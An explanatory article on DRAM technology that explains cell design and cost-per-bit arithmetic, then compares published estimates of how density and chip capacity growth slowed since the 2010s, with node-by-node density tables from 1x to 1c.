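# The slowdown in DRAM density and cost per bit since the 2010s

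## How a DRAM chip stores bits and how its cost is calculated

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the main working memory of computers, phones and AI accelerators (the chips that run AI models). It holds the programs and data that a processor is using and loses them when the power goes off. For several decades, manufacturers fitted more bits onto each square millimetre of silicon every year, and the price of a bit fell by a third or more a year. Both trends have slowed since about 2010. The size of the slowdown depends on the measure used, because bit density, the cost of making a bit and the market price of a bit change at different rates.

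### The memory cell

A DRAM chip stores each bit in a cell made of one transistor and one capacitor. The presence or absence of a small electric charge in the capacitor represents 1 or 0, and the transistor is the switch between the capacitor and the rest of the chip. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) traces the cell to Robert Dennard, who invented it at IBM in 1967. The basic architecture has hardly changed since the late 1970s.

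The cells form a grid. A wordline is a wire along one row, and a voltage on it switches on all the transistors in that row. A bitline is a wire along one column that carries charge into and out of the cells. When a wordline switches on, all the cells in its row discharge at once, each onto its own bitline. An appendix to *Autoformalizing Memory Specifications with Agents* (2026) explains that sense amplifiers, small circuits at the ends of the bitlines, detect the resulting signals and hold the row's contents while the chip sends out the part the processor requested.

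The amplifiers are necessary because the signal is tiny. In *System-Technology Co-Optimization of Bitline Routing and Bonding Pathways in Monolithic 3D DRAM*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) use a capacitance of 4 femtofarads for a cell of the recent 1b generation and 20 for the bitline. When the transistor opens, the charge spreads over both, so the bitline's voltage shifts by only 4/(4 + 20), or one sixth, of the original voltage difference between them. Lee and colleagues put the margin left for the amplifier to detect at 54 millivolts. The amplifier compares the bitline with an idle neighbour, enlarges the difference and drives a full-strength value back into the cell, so reading a bit also restores it. Because the capacitors leak, the chip also has to refresh its bits regularly even when they aren't being read, as often as about every 32 milliseconds according to Patel and colleagues.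 The memory is called "dynamic" because of this constant rewriting.

This limits how far a cell can shrink, because a smaller cell leaves less room for a capacitor that must still produce a readable signal. DRAM makers also cannot store several bits in one cell, as flash makers do. SK hynix, one of the three large DRAM manufacturers, notes that because DRAM holds one bit per cell, its cost per bit must fall by physical means.

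### Wafers, dies and nodes

Manufacturers make hundreds of chips on a round silicon wafer 300 millimetres across, then cut the wafer into rectangular dies, each of which is one chip. Micron, another of the three manufacturers (Samsung is the third), says the process takes more than a thousand steps, and a defect at any of them can ruin a die. Yield is the share of dies that work. In an example from the University of North Dakota's *Chip Manufacturing Process*, 17 out of 20 dies pass their tests, so the yield is 85%.

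A node is a manufacturing generation. Chipmakers used to name each DRAM node by a length in nanometres, usually the half-pitch of the cell array, which is half the distance from one line of a repeating pattern to the next. Below 20 nanometres they stopped giving exact lengths, and the nodes since then are called, in order, 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c. Micron writes the last three as 1α, 1β and 1γ. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart and measures them, puts a D in front of each name, as in D1a.

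Samsung announced mass production of 1x chips in April 2016 (Samsung, 2016) and of 1y chips in December 2017 (Samsung, 2017). Micron was first with 1z, in August 2019, according to Printed Electronics Now's *Micron Commences Volume Production of 1z Nanometer DRAM Process Node* (2019), and Micron says it began shipping 1α chips in volume in early 2021. AppleInsider reported that in November 2022 Micron was sending 1b samples to phone makers, and Samsung began mass production of 1b in May 2023 (Samsung, 2023). SK hynix announced the first 1c chip in August 2024 and planned volume shipments for 2025 (SK hynix, 2024). By August 2026, 1c products were in mass production, according to Jung, Min and Kim (2026) in *NOVA*.

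These years are accurate to within about a year. Makers often announce chips before they reach the market. TechInsights (2019) dates the three large makers' move to 1x to 2017 and 2018, well after Samsung's press release.

### Feature size, cell area and density

Feature size (F) is the nominal smallest half-pitch of a node. Engineers use it to compare cell layouts across nodes. One line and the space beside it span 2F, so the smallest possible cell at the crossing of two wires measures 2F by 2F, or 4F². Patel and colleagues write that DRAM makers used an 8F² layout until about 2007 and have used 6F² since.

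Cell area is the area of silicon, in square micrometres, that one bit's transistor and capacitor occupy. SemiWiki's *Lithovision 2020* (2020) defines bit density as the die's capacity in gigabits divided by its area in square millimetres. Bit density depends on both cell area and array efficiency, which is the share of the die that the cells cover. Sense amplifiers, wordline drivers, control logic and input-output circuits take up the rest of the die.

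Because cells fill only part of the die, shrinking them does not shrink the die in proportion. Going from 8F² to 6F² cuts the cell's area by a quarter, which would fit a third more dies on a wafer if cells filled the whole die. Design & Reuse's *Process vs. density in DRAMs* reports that Mark Durcan, then Micron's chief technology officer, put the actual gain at about 20%. That would be the expected gain if cells covered two thirds of the die, since the die would then shrink by a sixth and a wafer would hold a fifth more of them.

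### One die worked through

Samsung's 1b die for LPDDR5X, a low-power type of DRAM for phones and some servers, has a nominal capacity of 16 gigabits (Gb), or 2 gigabytes (GB). The die analysed in TechInsights' *Samsung K4K6E165YE D1b 16Gb LPDDR5X Process Analysis* came from a package of eight such dies in a Vivo X200 Pro phone. The die measures 6.55 by 5.60 millimetres, or 36.68 mm², according to Choe's *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook* (2025). The wordlines repeat every 32.6 nanometres and the bitlines every 37.6, and multiplying these two pitches gives the cell area, 0.00123 µm².

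Memory capacities are binary, so 16 gigabits means 16 × 2³⁰ bits. The rest is arithmetic:

- Number of cells: 16 × 2³⁰ = 17.18 billion
- Area of the cells: 17.18 billion × 0.00123 µm² = 21.1 mm²
- Array efficiency: 21.1 ÷ 36.68 = 58%
- Bit density: 16 ÷ 36.68 = 0.436 Gb/mm²

The true array efficiency is slightly higher, because the count leaves out the spare cells that manufacturers include to replace faulty ones. The same calculation gives a similar result for an older die. TechInsights' *Micron D1α, '14 nm'! The Most Advanced Node Ever on DRAM!* describes an 8Gb die of 25.41 mm² with cells of 0.001672 µm², so the cells cover about 57% of the die.

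Density is best calculated from measured areas, and the nanometre figure attached to a node is best treated as a label. Choe lists the feature size, F, for the Samsung die as 12.5 nanometres, so 6 × F² gives 0.00094 µm², almost a quarter below the measured cell area. The reason seems to be that this F is one third of the bitline pitch. A cell 3F wide and 2F deep would then need a wordline pitch of 25 nanometres, but the real pitch is 32.6. Micron describes node names as referring to the half-pitch of the active area (the strips of silicon that hold the transistors), which would make F about 11.8 nanometres for the same die. Nominal ranges differ even more from measured values. Hertz (2021), in *Micron Unveils 1α DRAM Process Node*, gives 13 to 11 nanometres for 1z, whereas the TechInsights measurement in Signal Integrity Journal's *Inside Samsung's D1z LPDDR5 DRAM with EUVL* is 15.7 for Samsung's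 version.

Confusing binary and decimal units is another source of error. Sixteen binary gigabits are 7.4% more than 16 billion bits, and two different densities have been published for the same Samsung die. ETN's Finnish news item *Samsung ahtaa jo DRAM-gigabitin reiluun 2 neliömilliin* gives 0.436 Gb/mm², which is 16 gigabits divided by the die area of 36.68 mm². Choe gives 446.67 megabits per mm², which is 16,384 ÷ 36.68, since a binary gigabit contains 1,024 megabits. Both are correct, but converting 446.67 megabits to 0.447 gigabits by moving the decimal point overstates the density by 2.4%. In decimal units, the density is 468 million bits per mm².

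Choe's table comparing 1b dies uses both conventions. The Samsung and SK hynix densities follow from 16,384 megabits and the Micron density from 16,000. The last two columns below compare all three dies on the same basis.

| 16Gb die, 1b node | Die area (mm²) | Cell area (µm²) | Density as published (Mb/mm²) | 16 ÷ die area (Gb/mm²) | Array efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 36.68 | 0.00123 | 446.67 | 0.436 | 58% |
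| SK hynix | 37.98 | 0.00125 | 431.40 | 0.421 | 57% |
| Micron | 36.78 | 0.00133 | 435.0 | 0.435 | 62% |

Samsung's lead over Micron drops from 2.7% to 0.3%. Micron's cells are 8% larger than Samsung's, but its other circuits take up less of the die, so the two companies' chips store nearly the same number of bits per square millimetre.

### From the cost of a wafer to the cost of a bit

A manufacturer pays to process a whole wafer, and the cost of a bit depends on how many working bits come off it:

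cost per bit = processed-wafer cost ÷ (bits per wafer × yield) + test and packaging cost per bit

Bits per wafer is the capacity of one die times the number of dies. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of 70,686 mm², enough for 1,927 of Samsung's dies by simple division. That overstates the number, as Northeastern University's *Integrated Circuit Cost* points out, because rectangles do not fit along a round edge. A common correction, which Baas teaches at the University of California, Davis, subtracts the dies lost there. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A:

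dies per wafer = π(d/2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A)

This gives about 1,817 dies, or 3,634 gigabytes per wafer before any losses to defects. Manufacturers often announce progress in bits per wafer. For example, Micron's *1 gamma technology brief* reports over 30% more bits per wafer than 1β for a 16Gb die. These figures don't include the cost of processing the wafer, which may also have changed.

Yield depends on die size. The University of North Dakota's notes use the approximation

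yield = 1 ÷ (1 + defects per unit area × die area)ⁿ

where n is a number that fits factory experience. A large die is more likely to contain a defect, and each defect then wastes more silicon.

Generic wafer costs, not specific to DRAM, can illustrate the formula. MSOE's *Integrated Circuit Costs* (2024), lecture notes from an American engineering school, puts the cost of a 300-millimetre wafer at $1,200 for a mature process and $5,000 for a new one. At $5,000 and an assumed yield of 90%, the wafer would produce 1,635 good dies at $3.06 each, or $1.53 per gigabyte before test and packaging. At $1,200, the same calculation gives 37 cents per gigabyte.

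Test and packaging can be a large part of the total cost for small dies. Lecture slides from Worcester Polytechnic Institute give the example of a $4,000 wafer with 1,319 dies that pass the first test. Packaging them at $1.70 each adds $2,242. Of the packaged chips, 1,253 pass the final test, so each good chip costs $4.98. Packaging accounts for more than a third of that, including the cost of packaging the 66 chips that fail and are discarded.

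Cost per bit in this sense is what a manufacturer spends. Outsiders mostly have to estimate it, and their estimates depend on their assumptions. For instance, the costs per gigabit in SemiWiki's presentation are calculated as if every factory were newly built, with all its equipment still to pay off. Price per bit is what a buyer pays. It has to cover research, overheads and profit as well as manufacturing, and it also moves with supply and demand, so it can rise or fall without a matching change in manufacturing cost. According to Patel and colleagues, 16Gb chips sold for around $3 per gigabyte when they were new, climbed to nearly $5 and later came back to about $3. Large buyers negotiate a contract price with the memory makers, usually each quarter, while smaller lots trade at a spot price that can change daily.

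### Annual rates

Sources report progress in multiples over different periods: so many times per decade, a doubling every so many months, a percentage per node. To compare them, one converts each to an annual rate. If density goes from D1 to D2 over a number of years, the annual growth rate g is

g = (D2/D1)^(1/years) − 1

Patel and colleagues give a hundredfold rise per decade for DRAM's best period and a twofold rise per decade for the most recent one. These equal about 58% a year (the tenth root of 100 is 1.585) and 7% a year (the tenth root of 2 is 1.072). The fast period is also commonly described as a doubling every 18 months, which is nearly the same rate, since 2^(1/1.5) − 1 is about 59% a year.

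If the processing cost and yield of a wafer stay the same, the cost per bit falls by a smaller percentage than density grows. A 58% annual increase in bits per wafer lowers the cost per bit by 1 − 1/1.58, or 37%, a year. The difference is small at 7% growth, which lowers the cost per bit by about 6.5% a year.

The number of years in the formula needs as much care as the multiple, especially when a source reports its gain per node rather than per year. Micron's 30% increase in bits per wafer works out to 14% a year if the nodes are two years apart, but 9% if they are three years apart.

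## How fast density grew in earlier decades, and why estimates of the slowdown disagree

Published estimates of DRAM's recent growth range from 7% to 23% a year. For earlier decades, estimates based on products range from 26% to 59%, while one series of conference prototypes gives 11%. Much of the spread arises because the estimates measure different quantities. Most long series track chip capacity, because every datasheet lists it. Calculating bit density also requires the die area, which datasheets usually omit, so density series rely on conference papers or on firms that open chips and measure them. Capacity grows faster than density when dies get larger and more slowly when they shrink.

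### Chip capacity

Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, date the first 8Gb DRAM dies to 2014 and write that quadrupling that capacity will take more than ten years. Earlier fourfold increases took three to six years. Capacity per die therefore used to grow by 26% to 59% a year (4^(1/6) is 1.26 and 4^(1/3) is 1.59), and since 2014 it has grown by less than 15% a year (4^(1/10) is 1.149).

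Other dates support the recent figure. In February 2024, ten years after the first 8Gb dies, Samsung was due to present a 32Gb die at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC). TechInsights' *ISSCC 2024* lists it as a DDR5 chip, the current standard type for servers and PCs, made on 1b, the fifth 10-nanometre-class process. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM placed beside AI chips, shows the same pace. Ma and Patterson give a maximum of 1 gigabyte per die for the HBM generation of 2016 and 4 gigabytes for that of 2026. They add that flash memory still doubles its capacity every three years, which is growth of 26% a year.

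These figures describe the largest dies. Mutlu, Ghose and colleagues (2020), in *A Modern Primer on Processing in Memory*, instead track the most common DDR chip of each year. They find that its capacity rose about 128-fold between 1999 and 2017, or 31% a year. They also cite an older estimate that DRAM capacity doubles every three years, and note that this pace was slowing. The 31% rate averages fast and slow years, so it can't be used to date the slowdown.

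### The datasheet survey and the choice of starting year

The same problem affects the most detailed capacity series, in *Rethinking the Producer-Consumer Relationship in Modern DRAM-Based Systems* (2024). Minesh Patel of ETH Zürich (not Dylan Patel, who co-wrote *The Memory Wall*), Shahroodi and colleagues collected 58 datasheets from 19 manufacturers, published between 1970 and 2021. They write that capacity growth has slowed markedly since 2010, and give an exponential growth factor of 0.341 per year for 1970–2000 and 0.278 for 2000–2020.

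The percentages these factors represent depend on the base of the exponent. A factor of 0.341 means growth of 27% a year in base 2, 41% in base e and 119% in base 10. A least-squares line through the 30 chips from 1970 to 2000 in the paper's appendix has a slope of 0.335 with natural logarithms, 0.483 with base 2 and 0.145 with base 10. The base must therefore be e, and the published factors equal 41% and 32% a year.

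A fall from 41% to 32% is mild compared with the slowdown that Ma and Patterson describe. The main reason is the split at 2000, which puts the fast growth of the 2000s in the same period as the slow growth of the 2010s. The largest chips on the list show the difference:

- From 1 kilobit in 1970 to 256 megabits in 1999: 54% a year
- From 256 megabits in 1999 to 4Gb in 2010: 29% a year
- From 4Gb in 2010 to 16Gb in 2018: 19% a year

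Both datasheets from 2021 are still for 16Gb chips. Counted to that year, the last rate drops to 13%.

The estimates also depend on which chips are included. Of the ten chips that the survey dates to 2000 and 2001, six hold 16 megabits or less, although Samsung already had a 256-megabit chip in 1999. Small chips of older types stay on sale for years. Including these six lowers the starting point of the second period, which makes later growth look steeper. The table compares the published rates with lines fitted in two ways to the data in the appendix.

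| Annual growth in chip capacity | 1970–2000 | 2000–2020 | 2010–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published growth factors | 41% | 32% | not given |
| Line through every chip listed | 40% | 46% | 18% |
| Line through the largest chip of each year | 44% | 34% | 17% |

When every chip is included, capacity grew faster after 2000 than before, so the slowdown disappears. When only the largest chip of each year is included, the result resembles the published one. Both methods give a rate of 17% or 18% for the years since 2010. The choice of chips therefore affects this recent rate much less than it affects the comparison between the two long periods, although the recent rate is based on only 14 chips.

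### The claim that density doubles once a decade

Patel, Koch and Tanj describe the largest slowdown of any source here, from a hundredfold rise in density per decade (58% a year) to a twofold rise (7% a year). Both rates need correcting.

The hundredfold figure reflects DRAM's best years. It comes from a doubling every 18 months, which the article describes in one place as growth in bit density and in another as growth in capacity per chip. That rate equals a fourfold increase every three years, the fastest pace in Ma and Patterson's range. Patel, Shahroodi and colleagues found a lower average of 41% a year for 1970–2000, which raises capacity about 30-fold in a decade.

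One series did keep up the faster pace for over a decade. *User Mode Memory Page Management* (2011) tracks the memory sticks that gave American consumers the most capacity per dollar. Their capacity rose 250-fold between 1997 and 2009, or 58% a year. However, a stick carries several chips, and the best-value size depends on prices as well as technology. The paper predicted that exponential growth would continue through the following decade. At the same rate, capacity would have risen another 250-fold by 2021, but the capacity of the largest chip in the datasheet survey rose only fourfold between 2010 and 2021.

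The twofold figure for the last decade is too low if it refers to density. Choe (2017) measured 0.189 Gb/mm² on Samsung's first 10-nanometre-class die, an 8Gb chip that entered mass production in 2016. Samsung's 1b die, from the process that entered mass production in 2023, has 0.436 Gb/mm² according to the areas in Choe (2025). Density therefore grew 2.3-fold in seven years, or about 13% a year, a rate that more than triples it in a decade. Doubling in a decade requires only about 7% a year, which would have raised the 2016 die's density to 0.30 Gb/mm² over the same seven years. The 13% rate is approximate because it compares a DDR4 chip with a low-power phone chip, whose surrounding circuits differ, but that does not easily explain the gap between 7% and 13%.

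The capacity of the most common die seems to have roughly doubled. Patel, Koch and Tanj write that 16Gb chips became available in high volume eight years before their article, so around 2016, and were still the most common in 2024. The first 16Gb chip in the datasheet survey is from 2018, and the survey's only chip from 2017 holds 8Gb. If 8Gb was also the most common capacity in 2017, the capacity of the most common die doubled in seven years, or grew about 10% a year.

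Capacity lagged behind density because manufacturers can use a density gain either to put more bits on a die of the same size or to fit the same number of bits on a smaller die, so that each wafer holds more dies. Samsung's 8Gb die of 2016 covered about 42 mm² (8 Gb ÷ 0.189 Gb/mm²). Its 16Gb die on 1b covers 37 mm², so capacity doubled while the area shrank by 13%. A 32Gb die at the same density would need 73 mm², which would lower the yield. Density could therefore have kept rising steadily, though more slowly, during the long run of 16Gb chips.

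At the measured rate of 13% a year, DRAM density is growing only slightly slower than the density of logic chips, such as processors. Patel, Koch and Tanj put the recent improvement in logic density at 30% to 40% every two years, which is 14% to 18% a year. They describe DRAM as far behind, which would be true if its density were growing at 7% a year.

Even among density figures, the rate depends on whether the source measures cells or whole dies. *Scaling DRAM Technology to Meet Future Demands*, a tutorial by Woo, Elsasser and colleagues (2026), puts array efficiency, the share of the die occupied by memory cells, at about 50%. If the rest of the die shrinks at a different rate from the cells, cell density and whole-die density grow at different rates too. Choe (2017) found that when Samsung moved from its 20-nanometre process to its 18-nanometre one, the cell became 21.2% smaller, which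 would fit 27% more cells into the same area. The density of the whole die rose by 32.8%, because the surrounding circuits shrank even more than the cells. If the surrounding circuits shrink less than the cells, a series based on cell area overstates the growth in whole-die density.

### The claim that growth has been steady

Other writers dispute that there has been much of a slowdown. IEEE Spectrum's *DRAM's Moore's Law Is Still Going Strong* (2022) cites a 16Gb chip from Micron that is 35% denser than the company's previous generation. That is a large gain for one node, but spread over two or three years it is only 16% or 11% a year, well below the rates of earlier decades. The headline is therefore true only in the sense that density was still rising.

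*Debunking Myths About DRAM Market Trends* (Adrian, 2025) gives a longer series for prototype DRAM chips presented at ISSCC. It is an article on a circuit-board supplier's website that retells an older column. According to the article, the chips' density grew tenfold every 11 years from 1999 to 2023, or 23% a year, with no clear break. Their feature sizes halved every six years before 1998 and about every seven years from 1998 to 2023. If the cell layout stays the same, halving the feature size quadruples density, so density growth would have slowed only slightly, from 26% to 22% a year.

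Adrian's main argument is that linear chart axes distort the trend. On a linear axis, a fall from 100 to 50 nanometres takes up five times as much height as a fall from 20 to 10, although both are halvings, so feature size seems to stop shrinking after about 2010. A linear chart of density gives the opposite impression. At 23% a year, density rises about 144-fold in 24 years, but the first 11 of those years take up only 6% of the chart's height, so density seems flat until 2010 and seems to rise steeply after 2014. On a logarithmic axis, equal percentage changes take up equal heights, so constant growth is a straight line.

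Adrian is right about this, and it is a mistake to infer a slowdown from a linear chart of feature size. But the slower rates above are calculated from the ratio between two capacities or densities and the number of years between them, so they don't depend on how a chart looks.

A straight line on a logarithmic chart can also hide a slowdown if the points are scattered. Suppose density grew by just under 30% a year for 15 years and then by 13% a year for nine. The total growth would be about 144-fold, the same as with a steady 23% a year over those 24 years. The two paths would be furthest apart in the fifteenth year, when density would be about twice as high on the path that slows. Chips from a single year can differ by as much. Patel, Koch and Tanj note, for example, that an HBM die is about twice the size of a standard DDR die of the same capacity. To tell the two paths apart, one would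 have to fit the years before and after a suspected break separately. *Technology Integration Trend*, by Wong, Akarvardar and colleagues, offers data for such a test in a downloadable collection covering DRAM and other chips from ISSCC, similar conferences and journals since 1988.

Measured dies show that product density did not keep growing at 23% a year. At that rate, it would have risen from 0.189 Gb/mm² in 2016 to about 0.8 in 2023, nearly twice the density of Samsung's 1b die. Feature sizes also did not halve in seven years, which would have taken Samsung from 18 nanometres in 2016 to 9 in 2023. Choe (2025) lists 12.5 nanometres for the 1b die, a pace at which halving takes about 13 years, though the 18 and 12.5 nanometre figures may not use exactly the same definition.

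### Prototypes and products

The prototypes' density probably grew faster than the products' because the prototypes started on older processes. Adrian places the ISSCC chips of about 2014 at 29 to 25 nanometres, those of 2016 at 25, and those of 2017 at 21 to 20. Samsung (2016) reports that it began mass-producing 20-nanometre chips in February 2014 and 10-nanometre-class chips in April 2016. The conference chips were therefore about three years behind the most advanced factory in the middle of the decade. They had caught up by February 2024, since Samsung's 32Gb chip used the 1b process that had entered mass production the year before.

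At 23% a year, density rises 6.4-fold between 2014 and 2023. The gap between 27 nanometres, the middle of Adrian's range, and Samsung's 20 accounts for a factor of (27/20)², or 1.8, of that rise. Without that factor, density rises about 3.5-fold, or 15% a year, which is close to the rate of the measured dies. The 15% is only a rough estimate because node names are imprecise, but the catch-up is large enough to explain most of the difference between the two series.

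Prototypes lagging behind products is unsurprising, because engineers can demonstrate a new circuit on an older process. SemiAnalysis (2026) notes that ISSCC focuses much more on integration and circuits than the other main chip conferences do, and that its relevance to the industry has varied from year to year. The memory chips in the SemiAnalysis report on the 2026 meeting include HBM4, LPDDR6 and GDDR7, which can be important for their new interfaces even if their cells are not the densest of the year.

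In the 1990s, prototypes had far more capacity than products. Adrian reports that the largest capacity among prototypes presented at ISSCC rose only about eightfold from 1995 to 2014, or 11% a year. Patel, Shahroodi and colleagues cite an 8Gb chip from the 2014 conference. If that was the largest of its year, the 1995 record was about 1Gb. The two 1997 datasheets in their survey are for 16Mb chips, and the first 1Gb datasheet dates from 2007. Prototypes thus led products by about 12 years at 1Gb, but by only about one year at 8Gb, for which the first datasheet is from 2015. Product capacity grew much faster than prototype capacity, rising 512-fold from 1997 to 2015, or 41% a year.

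Chips presented at conferences understate the growth of product capacity up to 2014 and probably overstate the growth of product density after that. Both errors make the slowdown look smaller.

Adrian's figures for capacity after 2014 are unusable because they contradict each other. According to the article, the maximum doubled over eight years but also grew by 32% a year. Doubling over eight years is growth of 9% a year, while 32% a year for eight years is a ninefold increase, which would have produced a chip of over 70Gb. Samsung's chip for the 2024 conference held 32Gb, which is growth of 15% a year from the 8Gb chip of 2014, the same as Ma and Patterson's upper limit for products.

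### The estimates compared

The table gives every series as an annual rate, calculated with the formulas above where a source reports a multiple or an exponent instead.

| Source | Quantity | Period | Growth as reported or calculated | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Patterson | Capacity of new dies | Before 2014 | 4× in 3–6 years | 26–59% |
| Ma and Patterson | Capacity of new dies | Since 2014 | 4× in over 10 years | Under 15% |
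| Patel, Shahroodi and colleagues | Capacity in datasheets | 1970–2000 | Factor of 0.341 | 41% |
| Patel, Shahroodi and colleagues | Capacity in datasheets | 2000–2020 | Factor of 0.278 | 32% |
| Patel, Shahroodi and colleagues, refitted | Capacity in datasheets | 2010–2021 | Line through 14 chips | 18% |
| Mutlu and colleagues | Capacity of the most common DDR chip | 1999–2017 | 128× | 31% |
| *User Mode Memory Page Management* | Capacity of the best-value memory stick | 1997–2009 | 250× | 58% |
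| Patel, Koch and Tanj | Density, also described as capacity | Best period | 100× per decade | 58% |
| Patel, Koch and Tanj | Density | Decade to 2024 | 2× | 7% |
| Choe (2017) and Choe (2025) | Density of Samsung dies | 2016–2023 | 2.3× | 13% |
| Adrian | Density of ISSCC prototypes | 1999–2023 | 10× in 11 years | 23% |
| Adrian | Largest capacity at ISSCC | 1995–2014 | 8× | 11% |

Among the series that follow products, growth rates depend more on the period than on whether the series measures capacity or density. The rates are at least 26% for every period that ended by 2014 and between 7% and 18% for every period that began in 2010 or later. The two series that span both periods, from 1999 to 2017 and from 2000 to 2020, give 31% and 32% because they average fast years with slow ones. The finding of a slowdown therefore doesn't depend on which product series one uses, or on whether one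 counts the largest or the most common die. Only the prototypes show steady growth, and they were catching up with production chips in those years.

Density has kept rising. Even by the lowest estimate, it doubles in a decade, and the density of the measured dies more than doubled in seven years.

The size of the slowdown is less certain. The doubling time rose from three years to a little over four if we compare the slowest early rate with the fastest recent one, but from 18 months to ten years if we compare the fastest early rate with the slowest recent one. Neither comparison is fair, since each combines the extremes of different series. The starting date is also uncertain, because in the datasheets the growth of the largest chips slowed after 1999 and again after 2010.

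The best recent estimate of density growth is the 13% a year from Samsung's dies, because it is based on measured areas of chips that one manufacturer sold in volume. At that rate density doubles in a little under six years. No series here measures the density of products before 2010 in the same way, so the earlier rate has to be estimated from capacity. The best guide is the datasheet survey, in which capacity grew 41% a year from 1970 to 2000, doubling about every two years. If manufacturers also enlarged their dies in those decades, density grew more slowly than capacity, and its slowdown has been smaller than the drop from 41% to 13% suggests.

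## Density node by node from 1x to 1c

Each DRAM node since 1x has stored roughly 20% to 40% more bits per square millimetre than the node before it. New nodes have arrived about every two years, so density has grown by about 13% a year. The gain per node has not shrunk since 1x, but it is far too small to match the growth rates of earlier decades. The evidence comes from laboratories that open chips and measure them, and their results sometimes contradict manufacturers' announcements. Two chips from the same node can differ in density by more than a new node usually adds.

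### The measurements

Most of the measurements come from TechInsights. Jeongdong Choe, a senior fellow there who used to work for Samsung and SK hynix, has published many of them. Densities below are in binary gigabits, so Samsung's 1b die is listed at 0.436 Gb/mm² rather than 0.447.

Samsung's phone chips form the longest series from one manufacturer. Choe reported in Semiconductor Digest in 2019 that an 8Gb LPDDR4X die on 1y from Samsung's Galaxy S10 phones had a density of 0.237 Gb/mm². This was 25.4% higher than that of the 1x version, which therefore had 0.189 Gb/mm², the same as Samsung's first 1x DDR4 chip. The previous section calculated the 13% rate from a DDR4 chip and a phone chip. Mixing the two types did not distort the rate, since using phone chips at both ends gives the same result.

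For the nodes in between, *Samsung D1z LPDDR5 DRAM with EUV Lithography (EUVL)* (Choe, 2021) compares Samsung's 1y and 1z dies, and TechInsights' *Samsung 1a 16Gb LPDDR5X DRAM Transistor* gives the area of a 1a die from a Galaxy S23 Ultra. SK hynix's density can be tracked through three 16Gb DDR5 dies. Choe's *Industry-leading DDR5 Technology* includes the oldest in a comparison of the first DDR5 chips, and TechInsights' *SK Hynix D1a EUV 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM Transistor Characteristics* covers the 1a die.

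Semiconductor Engineering's *Micron D1α, The Most Advanced Node Yet On DRAM* gives Micron's DDR4 densities on 1z and 1α. TechInsights' *Discover the Inaugural Analysis Reports on D1β DRAM* covers Micron's 1β die, taken from an iPhone 15 Pro. The only published density for 1c is for GDDR7, the memory used on graphics cards. Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026), in *ISSCC 2026*, compare it with that of older GDDR7 dies from the same conference.

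The years in the table are those of the phone, conference or report in which each die appeared, and can be several years after production on the node began.

| Node | Maker and type | Die capacity | Die area (mm²) | Density (Gb/mm²) | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | Samsung LPDDR4X | – | – | 0.189 (calculated) | before 2019 | Choe |
| 1y | Samsung LPDDR4X | 8Gb | – | 0.237 | 2019 | Choe |
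| 1y | Samsung LPDDR5 | 12Gb | 53.53 | 0.224 | 2021 | Choe |
| 1z | Samsung LPDDR5 | 12Gb | 43.98 | 0.273 | 2021 | Choe |
| 1z | Samsung LPDDR5 | 16Gb | 61.20 | 0.261 | 2021 | Choe |
| 1a | Samsung LPDDR5X | 16Gb | 46.95 | 0.341 | 2023 | TechInsights |
| 1b | Samsung LPDDR5X | 16Gb | 36.68 | 0.436 | 2024 | Choe |
| 1y | SK hynix DDR5 | 16Gb | 75.21 | 0.213 | 2021 | Choe |
| 1a | SK hynix DDR5 | 16Gb | 52.61 | 0.304 | undated | TechInsights |
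| 1b | SK hynix DDR5 | 16Gb | 37.98 | 0.421 | 2025 | Choe |
| 1y | Micron DDR4 | 8Gb | – | 0.205 | 2019 | Choe |
| 1z | Micron DDR4 | 16Gb | – | 0.247 | 2021 | Semiconductor Engineering |
| 1α | Micron DDR4 | 8Gb | 25.41 | 0.315 | 2021 | Semiconductor Engineering |
| 1β | Micron LPDDR5X | 16Gb | 36.78 | 0.435 | 2023 | TechInsights |
| G1 (like 2y) | CXMT DDR4 | 8Gb | 79.20 | 0.101 | 2025 | Choe |
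| G3 (like 1x) | CXMT LPDDR4X | 8Gb | 44.66 | 0.179 | 2025 | Choe |
| G4 (like 1z) | CXMT DDR5 | 16Gb | 66.99 | 0.239 | 2025 | Choe |
| 1z | Samsung GDDR7 | – | – | 0.192 | 2024 | Ahmad and colleagues |
| 1b | Samsung GDDR7 | – | – | 0.309 | 2025 | Ahmad and colleagues |
| 1c | SK hynix GDDR7 | – | – | 0.412 | 2026 | Ahmad and colleagues |
| 1c | SK hynix LPDDR6 | – | – | 0.59 (estimate) | 2026 | Ahmad and colleagues |

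CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), China's leading DRAM maker, has its own names for its nodes. Choe matches each one by cell size to a node of the three large makers; the 2y node came before 1x. G4 matches 1z in cell size and is also close to it in density over the whole die, with 0.239 Gb/mm² compared with 0.241 for Micron's first DDR5 die, which was made on 1z.

How far CXMT lags in density depends on which rival chip it is compared with. Tom's Hardware's *China-made DDR5 memory chips use less advanced chipmaking technology* reports an unofficial measurement by a Chinese researcher, in which CXMT's 16Gb die was 39% larger than a Samsung one. It is 76% larger than SK hynix's 1b die. *China's CXMT hits 12nm-class DRAM milestone* (Shilov, 2026) reports that CXMT has since reached a fifth generation, in the 12-nanometre class, that raises die capacity by 50%. Density rises by 50% only if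 the die stays the same size.

### The gain from each node

The fairest comparison is between dies of the same maker, type and capacity, and the table below comes as close to that as the measurements allow. Where a step covers two nodes, the last column gives the equal gain per node that would produce the same total.

| Step | Dies compared | Density gain | Gain per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x to 1y | Samsung LPDDR4X | 25% | 25% |
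| 1x to 1y | Micron DDR4 | 23% | 23% |
| 1y to 1z | Samsung 12Gb LPDDR5 | 22% | 22% |
| 1y to 1z | Micron DDR4, 8Gb and 16Gb | 20% | 20% |
| 1y to 1a | SK hynix 16Gb DDR5 | 43% | 20% |
| 1z to 1a | Samsung 16Gb LPDDR5 and LPDDR5X | 30% | 30% |
| 1z to 1α | Micron DDR4, 16Gb and 8Gb | 28% | 28% |
| 1a to 1b | Samsung 16Gb LPDDR5X | 28% | 28% |
| 1α to 1β | Micron 16Gb LPDDR5/5X | 42% | 42% |
| 1a to 1b | SK hynix 16Gb DDR5 | 39% | 39% |
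| 1z to 1b | Samsung GDDR7 | 61% | 27% |
| 1b to 1c | GDDR7, Samsung and SK hynix | 33% | 33% |

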